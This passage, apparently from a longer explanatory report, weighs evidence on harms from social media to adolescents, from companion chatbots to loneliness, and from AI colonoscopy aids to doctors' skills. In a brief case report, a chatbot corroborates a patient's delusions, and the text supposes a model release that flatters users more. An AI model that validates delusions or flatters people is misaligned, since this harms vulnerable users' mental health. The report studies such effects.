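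Long hours may also lead to compulsive use. In *Screen time and manic symptoms in early adolescents*, another ABCD analysis, problematic social media use accounted statistically for 48% of the association between screen time and later manic symptoms, and problematic gaming for 58%. These shares overlap, as they do for the causes of thyroid cancer. If time on an app causes compulsive use, which then causes harm, a study that adjusts for compulsive use will underestimate the harm from time on the app.

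### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from a much smaller cohort in Melbourne, made up of 1,195 children who answered yearly surveys from the age of 9 to 19. For each year from 12 to 18, Vijayakumar and colleagues compared heavy users of social media (more than two hours a day) with light users (less than one hour) on their mental health one year later. They adjusted for the previous year's mental health, bullying, sleep, exercise, parental support and social media use. Heavy use was associated with about six more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents (confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9), a relative risk of 1.29. The largest increase was among girls aged 12 and 13, at about 11 per 100, though the interval was wide (2.7 to 18.9). Overall, the results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive.

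Vijayakumar and colleagues call these increases small. But six in every 100 heavy users would be many teenagers across a whole country, so people who accept the number can still disagree about whether the harm is substantial. The study also has weaknesses. Only 54% of the invited children joined, 79% of those analysed had some missing data, which the researchers filled in statistically, and the teenagers reported their own use and symptoms.

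Nagata and colleagues (2025) dealt with confounding differently, by comparing each ABCD participant with that child's own usual level. Stable differences between children, such as genes or a difficult family, therefore can't easily explain the result. Children who used social media more than usual for them had more depressive symptoms a year later, but more symptoms did not predict more use. Parents rated the symptoms, so a gloomy child could not have inflated both measures.

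The effect was small. In the last year studied, one standard deviation more use predicted 0.09 standard deviations more symptoms, which is less than a quarter of a point on a scale where the average child scored 1.7. Children whose use was consistently high did not have consistently worse symptoms. That is hard to reconcile with damage that builds up over years, though three years may be too short to detect such damage.

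Other researchers point to large studies that found little sign of harm. The Independent's *Children’s social media addictions linked to mental health problems in new study* (2026) reports that a University of Manchester study of more than 25,000 pupils found "little evidence" that social media or gaming harmed mental health. Neil Humphrey, one of the study's authors, thinks young people's feelings may shape how they use social media and games, but not necessarily the reverse. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* cites an eight-year study in which time on social media did not predict changes in a teenager's depression. Its own results suggest that the important factor is how badly young adolescents feel when they compare themselves with people who seem better off.

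Results also depend on researchers' choices. Nagata and colleagues note that an Australian study using the same type of model on data from 2013 to 2015 found no effect in either direction. A Dutch study found that problematic use, but not the amount of use, predicted worse mental health. Nagata's team suggests that its results may differ because teenagers now use social media more and because its participants were younger. The Melbourne results fit the age explanation, since the associations there were also strongest in early adolescence.

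The two sides also object to each other's methods and conclusions. Vijayakumar and colleagues argue that many earlier reviews found weak effects because the underlying studies treated all screen time as the same or surveyed people only once. They add that comparing children with themselves over time, as Nagata and colleagues did, produces results that are hard to turn into policy. Nagata agrees that not all screen time is harmful and sees the main risk as use that children can't control. Humphrey would rather study what young people do online and whom they talk to.

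A small average effect in early adolescence seems more likely than none, because studies of two cohorts in different countries found one using different methods. The evidence doesn't show that social media explains most adolescent depression. An average can also hide a large effect on a few children, just as the average for all Hodgkin patients hid the risk to girls.

### Juries and company documents

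On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the verdict came a day after another verdict in New Mexico. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million and blamed designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies then appealed.

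A cohort study estimates risk across a group, but this jury had to decide what had harmed one person. If the associations are causal, compulsive use accounts for 53% of the suicidal behaviour among children with rising scores in the *JAMA* study, but social media accounts for only 22% of the high depressive symptoms among heavy users in Melbourne, using the formula (*RR* − 1)/*RR*. A US civil plaintiff generally must show that a claim is more likely than not true, so a verdict based on statistics alone would depend on which study and outcome the jurors used. They would also need evidence about the woman's own life and the products she used.

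A federal case in Oakland, California, focused more on the company's conduct. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that the judge mostly rejected both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, reports that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer protection claims. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what it knew from its own researchers. An eight-person jury would advise the judge, who would make the final decision.

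Internal documents can show what a company knew, when it knew it and why it chose a particular design, which a cohort study cannot. But an employee who raised concerns in a memo may have been wrong about the size or cause of the harm. Internal research is more useful if it includes experiments or records of what users saw, which outside scientists rarely have.

Meta settled with the 29 states for $17.1 billion during the trial. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal after raising concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential. Companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, so the size of the payment is not evidence of how much harm occurred.

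### What the feed showed each child

ABCD shares many strengths of the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study, including keeping in touch with most of its participants. It also enrolled most of the children before they were exposed, which the survivor study could not do. But its record of dose is less detailed than the survivors' hospital files. Researchers have an estimate of each child's daily hours of use and, for a few hundred children, three weeks of app times.

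Two 12-year-olds who each report two hours of use a day look the same in these data, but one may have watched football clips and messages from friends while the other saw a long run of posts about self-harm. If only the second kind of feed is harmful, averaging across both kinds will produce a small effect, and researchers won't be able to identify the children at high risk. They also can't tell whether the ranking model selected the harmful posts or a friend sent them.

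Cause and effect are harder to separate for a recommendation feed than for radiation treatment because the feed responds to the child. A radiation dose could not change in response to a breast cancer that appeared 20 years later. A girl who feels low may linger on sad videos, and the software will then show her more of them. Her mood has changed what she sees, which may in turn affect her mood, all within a few days. Yearly questionnaires can't separate these steps. Dated records of what she saw, combined with frequent measures of her mood, could at least show which changed first. Researchers could also compare children who spent the same amount of time watching different material.

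Long-running studies have not yet provided evidence about harms that take many years to appear. The main results from the Melbourne and ABCD studies concern mental health one year, or at most a few years, after the social media use they measured. The ABCD participants are now between 17 and 20, so the study cannot yet show whether a childhood spent with ranked feeds affects people at 30. It may still be running when they reach that age, but researchers will be able to reconstruct what the participants saw as children only if the companies kept records of it.

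## Companion chatbots and loneliness

People who talk to chatbots for company are lonelier, on average, than people who don't. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonelier by taking the place of friends. Something else, such as a divorce, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. All three explanations can be true of the same person. For example, a man who is lonely after his marriage ends might start talking to a chatbot in the evenings, then become lonelier because he turns down the occasional invitation.

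A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not determine why. Since 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one.

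### Who turns to a chatbot

Selection into use is easy to see among young Americans. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The odds were 1.9 times as high among those who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0). Some of them may have seen a doctor because a chatbot suggested it, but many probably had a mental health problem before they asked a chatbot about it.

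Researchers also have trouble deciding who counts as a companion user. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than twice Gallup's figure for a slightly older, international group. People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are a poor guide. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but slightly more than half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "companion". Among the 244 who donated their chats, more than 80% of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. If researchers sorted people by stated reason, they would put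 many companion users in the comparison group and probably underestimate any effect.

### Four surveys in a year

Researchers can learn more about the direction of cause and effect between chatbot use and loneliness by surveying the same people repeatedly and seeing which changes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) did this over 12 months with adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. Each time, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used a chatbot for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice about life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in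 each survey.

Folk and Dunn got different results from their two measures of loneliness, a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure of loneliness | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
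| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No |

Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. A person's sense of social connection is fairly stable, while feelings of isolation shift more easily, so she would not expect chatbot use to change social connection much. Her explanation is plausible, but answers to a single question also vary more by chance. Anyone who saw only the broader measure would have concluded that lonely people seek out chatbots and that chatbots do not make them lonelier. If chatbots slowly damage people's friendships, the broader measure should eventually show it, but one year may be too short to see it.

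Confounding is also possible even when chatbot use comes before isolation. Suppose a woman becomes mildly depressed in March, talks to a chatbot more over the spring and feels cut off from people by autumn. The depression may have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as moving house, a break-up or the birth of a child, and these did not lead to more chatbot use, but a depression that develops gradually would not appear on a list of life events. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

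The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is better than the evidence for the reverse, because that effect appeared with both measures. It also fits older experiments described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), in which people attributed more of a mind to AI agents after psychologists told them they were likely to end up alone.

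### A year later on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,182 American adults who already used Character.AI, and surveyed them again about 12 months later. Everyone had used the service for more than a month before joining the study, and half had used it for more than a year, so the researchers don't know what participants were like before they started. The study also excluded anyone who tried Character.AI and gave it up within a week, whether because it upset them or because they no longer needed it.

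Only 439 people (37%) completed the second survey, about half the share who completed a later questionnaire in one analysis of the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study. Most of the loss has an ordinary explanation, since about 700 of the 743 missing people had stopped using Prolific. But those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively at the start than those who didn't, and their well-being had been lower. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of who came back. The model relies on answers from the first survey, so it can't account for events during the year, such as a heavy user becoming too depressed to fill in questionnaires.

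The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. After accounting for earlier well-being and current use, they found that none of these measures at the first survey directly predicted well-being at the second. They did find very small indirect associations, of −0.03 standard deviations for intensity and −0.02 for companionship and disclosure. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile.

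An indirect association is the product of two steps. In the first, people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily a year later. In the second, people who used chatbots heavily at the later survey had lower well-being. The first step covers a year but shows only that habits last. The evidence of harm comes from the second step, where use and well-being were measured in the same questionnaire.

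A change during the year could have affected both chatbot use and well-being. For example, two women might use Character.AI equally and be equally content in January. One loses her job in the summer, starts spending her evenings with the chatbot and is unhappy by the following January. The model would link her heavier use to her lower well-being, although the job loss caused both. Adjusting for well-being at the first survey doesn't help, because the two women were equally content then.

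The lack of a direct association doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because the model holds current use constant. The direct association therefore excludes any harm from continued use, which is presumably how much of the harm would arise. Adding the direct and indirect associations gives a total of −0.05 to −0.06, which is a better guide to what heavier initial use predicts. The total is still small, and chance could easily explain the direct part.

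Zhang and colleagues think chatbots lower well-being by displacing time with other people. In their data, more intensive users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Some users may have seen few people for years before trying a chatbot.

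Effects may also vary between users. In the earlier Stanford survey, intensive use was associated with low well-being mainly among people with few friends and relatives to confide in. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use did. As with social media, a measure of problematic use may partly capture existing distress.

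### What random assignment adds

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who uses a chatbot, so loneliness cannot determine who uses it, and the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. But randomization provides this protection only for what the researchers assigned.

In the largest chatbot trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using one compares with not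 using one. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that the season or the holidays could explain this.

People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. This finding is observational, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because participants decided how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may well talk more. The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 28.

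The March 2025 version of the paper reported differences between the groups, including slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, but the revised abstract does not. The earlier analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the type of chatbot had itself affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who spends ten minutes a day on a text chatbot is therefore more unusual than someone who spends ten minutes on a voice chatbot, so comparing the two loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

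Guingrich and Graziano did include people who used no chatbot. They assigned 183 adults either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They used daily screenshots to check that people did so, and 155 finished. Neither loneliness nor social health (how people feel about their place among others) differed significantly between the groups. The chatbot users reported more desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

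With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. It would probably have missed effects as small as those in the Character.AI study, which would take a far larger trial to detect. Its results are evidence against a large average effect, in either direction, during the first three weeks.

The trial is also a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how a chatbot has affected them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had improved their relationships and social interactions, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were no better than those of other Replika users. Similarly, McBain and colleagues found that 92% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice considered it helpful, but this does not establish whether their mental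 health improved.

A chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. In another trial, described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a randomly chosen student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot could therefore do no harm compared with an evening alone and still leave someone worse off if it replaces an evening with a friend.

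### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence that AI use can make people lonelier comes from a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also spent more time socialising and met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

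This design tests people who had already chosen to use AI, and their loneliness didn't affect who stopped. It provides less evidence about companion chatbots, because 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. If the finding is right, people can lose some contact with others even if they don't treat a chatbot as a friend. For example, a student who used to ask a classmate about an assignment may now ask ChatGPT and miss the conversation that would have followed.

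The participants knew which group they were in, though, and people who give up AI for two weeks may deliberately see more of their friends. The difference in loneliness was also larger two weeks after that group went back to using AI (β = −0.16). If AI use itself kept people lonely, the benefit should have started to fade by then. Perhaps some of them kept up their new habits, or chance made the later difference look bigger.

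None of these trials can show what happens over years. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial covered at most their first weeks of using anything like one. Half of the Character.AI users had more than a year's experience before the first survey. A habit may need that long to crowd out friendships, and friends may take even longer to stop calling. Like small drug trials, these trials are also likely to miss rare harms.

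### Changes in what people write

Researchers can study longer periods by using what people have already written. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected Reddit posts by people who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep", covering the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They compared these people with users of other chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI.

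To make the groups comparable, the study used earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to become a Replika user, then compared people with similar likelihoods. This left 1,984 Replika users. The study used software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and similar problems to classify what everyone wrote. The table gives the difference between Replika users and each matched group.

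| Type of language | Compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people who had not posted about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |

Yuan and colleagues also compared how much each group changed from the year before to the year after. Language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose more among Replika users than in any other group. Those two results are the most consistent, while those for depression and anxiety depend on the comparison group.

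Matching reduces selection into use but can't remove it. Two people may write similar posts for months until one loses a partner and, a week later, joins a Replika forum. Matching on their earlier posts would not account for that loss. People may also first post on a forum well after they start using Replika, and some may start posting because they are already unhappy. Joining a forum where others discuss loneliness could change what a person writes about without changing how they feel. People who post about their chatbot are also a small, self-selected part of Replika's roughly 30 million users.

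Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people who used companion chatbots. The users described comfort and a place to speak freely, along with over-reliance and withdrawal from others. The chatbots could have both benefits and harms, but the interviews can't show how common either is.

### Searching psychiatric records

Health records include outcomes that doctors have assessed, but they rarely record chatbot use reliably. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Among more than 10 million notes, they found 181, from 126 patients, that mentioned chatbots or ChatGPT. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed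 to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

The 38 patients make up about 0.07% of the total, but that is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so many cases may be missing. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. The figure could also overstate harm, because a note that connects a chatbot with a delusion doesn't show that the patient would have been well without the chatbot.

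Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of notes describing potentially harmful chatbot use rose clearly over time. More people used chatbots over those years, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them, so the rise doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, still considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His caution is reasonable for a doctor while the evidence is incomplete, but it is weak evidence that chatbots cause harm.

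Single cases are even harder to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. They call for long-term studies of whole populations to find out how common such harms are.

### Records that a longer study would need

The longest of these studies that followed users directly lasted about a year, so none can show whether ten years with a companion chatbot affects someone's friendships or marriage. Researchers could keep surveying the same people, but far fewer participants would have to drop out. It would also help to enrol people before they start using a companion, just as the ABCD Study enrolled most of its children before they used social media. A third of young people in Gallup's survey already use AI this way, so researchers would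 need to start with children.

The year-long surveys also relied on people's own estimates of their use. The MIT and OpenAI trial recorded more than 300,000 messages and measured the time people spent, which shows that a company can provide this information when it takes part. As with recommendation feeds, researchers would need to know the content of the conversations as well as the time spent.

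A cancer patient's file lists the drugs they received, but a Character.AI user usually has no record of which model produced a conversation. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the company's model updates or changes in its moderation rules, so they could not tell whether the chatbots had changed between their two surveys. If a company releases a model that flatters people more, its users' exposure changes even if they spend the same amount of time with it. A study that averages across versions could miss a harmful one. Tests with simulated users and counts of reported incidents might reveal such a version sooner, though neither shows what happens to people over years.

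No pathology report can confirm loneliness, so researchers have to ask people how they feel, and the answer can depend on the question, as Folk and Dunn found. Researchers can confirm some related outcomes, including hospital admissions, suicide attempts that led to treatment, and deaths. To connect these with chatbots, they would need to know who used which chatbot, when and for how long. Much of that information would have to come from the companies, because doctors' notes seldom contain it and most young people who seek mental health advice from a chatbot tell nobody.

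## Doctors' skills after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Doctors who work with an AI aid are easier to study than chatbot users, because hospitals know when they installed the aid and many already keep count of what each doctor finds. The possible harm is deskilling, where doctors get worse at a task after software starts helping them with it. Deskilling can hurt patients when the software is off or makes a mistake. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy.

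### What the aid does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen while slowly pulling the tube back out. The doctor looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years unless they are removed. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals use this rate to judge quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. It is a crude measure, since a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one.

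The aid is software that analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether to remove it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, cites an analysis of 28 randomized trials in which the aid raised the detection rate by 20%, mainly because doctors found more very small growths. Results in everyday practice have been weaker. Margaret Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that her hospital tried an aid for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

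### Four Polish centres

Four Polish centres installed an AI aid in November and December 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a randomized trial. The aid was on some days and off others, so researchers could compare the same doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). They covered about three months on either side of the installation and excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

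| Period | Aid | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The main comparison is between the first two rows. Unassisted detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier value (0.53 to 0.89). The detection rate fell at all four centres.

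### Was the aid responsible?

The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for both hardly changed the estimate. But Budzyń and colleagues split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether only chance determined which of the later patients came on days without the aid.

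The doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Their total workload may have risen by less than the number of colonoscopies in the study did, because the study did not count the screening examinations that stopped. The best check would be withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, but the researchers had no data on it.

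The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the aid. Colonoscopies with the aid on can't serve as one, because the same doctors performed them. The detection rate in those colonoscopies was 25.3%, lower than before the installation, though chance could explain the difference. The doctors may have searched so much less carefully that this cancelled out the software's help. Or something else that winter may have lowered detection on all days, and the aid made up for part of the loss. The table fits both explanations equally well, but data from similar centres that had no aid during the same months could help to tell them apart.

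The adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually high ones. If a few doctors happened to find many adenomas in the autumn, the rate would probably have fallen in the winter even if nobody had lost any skill.

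Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues see the short period as a strength, since experienced doctors' performance should not drift much in that time. Both points are reasonable if the doctors' habits changed but their abilities did not. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's box to appear may search less carefully when the AI is off. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, people's eyes moved less when the aid was on, which gives this some support. A change of habit could begin within weeks and disappear just as fast, unlike radiation damage.

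Another objection is that doctors found the most dangerous growths, advanced adenomas, at about the same rate in both periods. They found about six of these larger or more abnormal adenomas per 100 colonoscopies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the study included only about 90 advanced adenomas, and its confidence interval allows for a fall of nearly half. The total number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this too could be chance.

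In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but call it "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding which growths matter. The study did not measure whether the doctors did this.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the size and consistency of the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, calling the study hypothesis-generating and recommending trials. The more cautious description is better. The aid could plausibly have made these doctors less careful, but the study can't separate that effect from the effects of other changes at the centres.

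### Studies in Japan and Norway

Two later studies did not find a decline. In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues compared 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre that had the aid in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that unassisted detection did not fall over three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

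In the Japanese study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without the aid. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out this worrying result and suggests that the aid distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. But a cancer is usually easier to see than a tiny adenoma, so it would be surprising if doctors using the aid missed half the cancers. Since the study was observational, patients with more serious disease may have been more likely to go to the rooms without the aid.

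The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI aid. The 13 doctors worked first without the aid, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more across 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
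|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the aid, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results after its removal were about the same as before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds (0.76 to 1.12). That range makes a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, but its low end would still mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. Like the Polish study, this one had no group of doctors who worked without the aid throughout.

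Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary effect on the Norwegian doctors could have worn off, which would fit a change of habit. But the timing doesn't explain the Japanese result, because that centre also continued to use the aid in half of its rooms.

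The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the ones the aid mostly helps doctors find. If doctors had become careless only about tiny adenomas, the Polish study could have detected the change, but the Norwegian study would have missed it. Such carelessness would also have smaller consequences for patients than missing larger adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer.

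Training with computer-aided detection may even improve doctors' unaided skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with it went on to do better colonoscopies without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### Other medical specialties

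*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports that there is no direct evidence of it in their field. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey were worried about deskilling, but their worry does not show that they have lost skills.

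Some of the evidence that people cite for deskilling is about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine when it is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. This is a serious problem for patients, but it happens while the AI is in use, and the experiment doesn't show that using AI makes readers worse at detecting cancer without it.

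A study of surgical training had a more encouraging result. Trainees learned to stitch wounds in kidney tissue with a surgical robot, and some had AI guidance on how to move the instruments. According to *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, those who had the guidance also did better in three sessions without it. But this doesn't show whether doctors would keep a skill over twenty years while AI does part of the work.

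Accounting offers a closer parallel to slow deskilling. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. None of the medical studies here followed doctors for nearly that long.

### From the doctor to the patient

A survivor who developed breast cancer after radiotherapy had received the radiation herself. With deskilling, the doctor is exposed to the AI but a patient is harmed, and that patient may not know the doctor has used AI. Suppose a doctor who has come to rely on the AI misses an adenoma when it is off. The patient goes home reassured, and seven years later the adenoma has become cancer. A study that followed only doctors would record a lower detection rate but not the cancer.

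None of these colonoscopy studies followed patients long enough to count later cancers. They relied on polyps and adenomas instead, which may predict later cancers less reliably when doctors use the aid. Doctors with high detection rates probably prevent more cancers because they search carefully. Software that raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas does not necessarily make the search more careful. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that the aid reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, the ACCEPT trial may eventually show whether it does.

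Breast screening research shows that it is possible to track whether cancer is found after an AI-assisted decision. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, or about 175 cancers in all. The trial tested AI-supported reading as a whole and did not measure how well radiologists could still read mammograms on their own.

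To find out whether deskilling causes cancers, researchers would have to link several kinds of records:

- A record of each colonoscopy, with the patient, doctor, date, reason, findings and withdrawal time, and whether the aid was on.
- The doctor's history with the aid, including the software version and any use at other hospitals.
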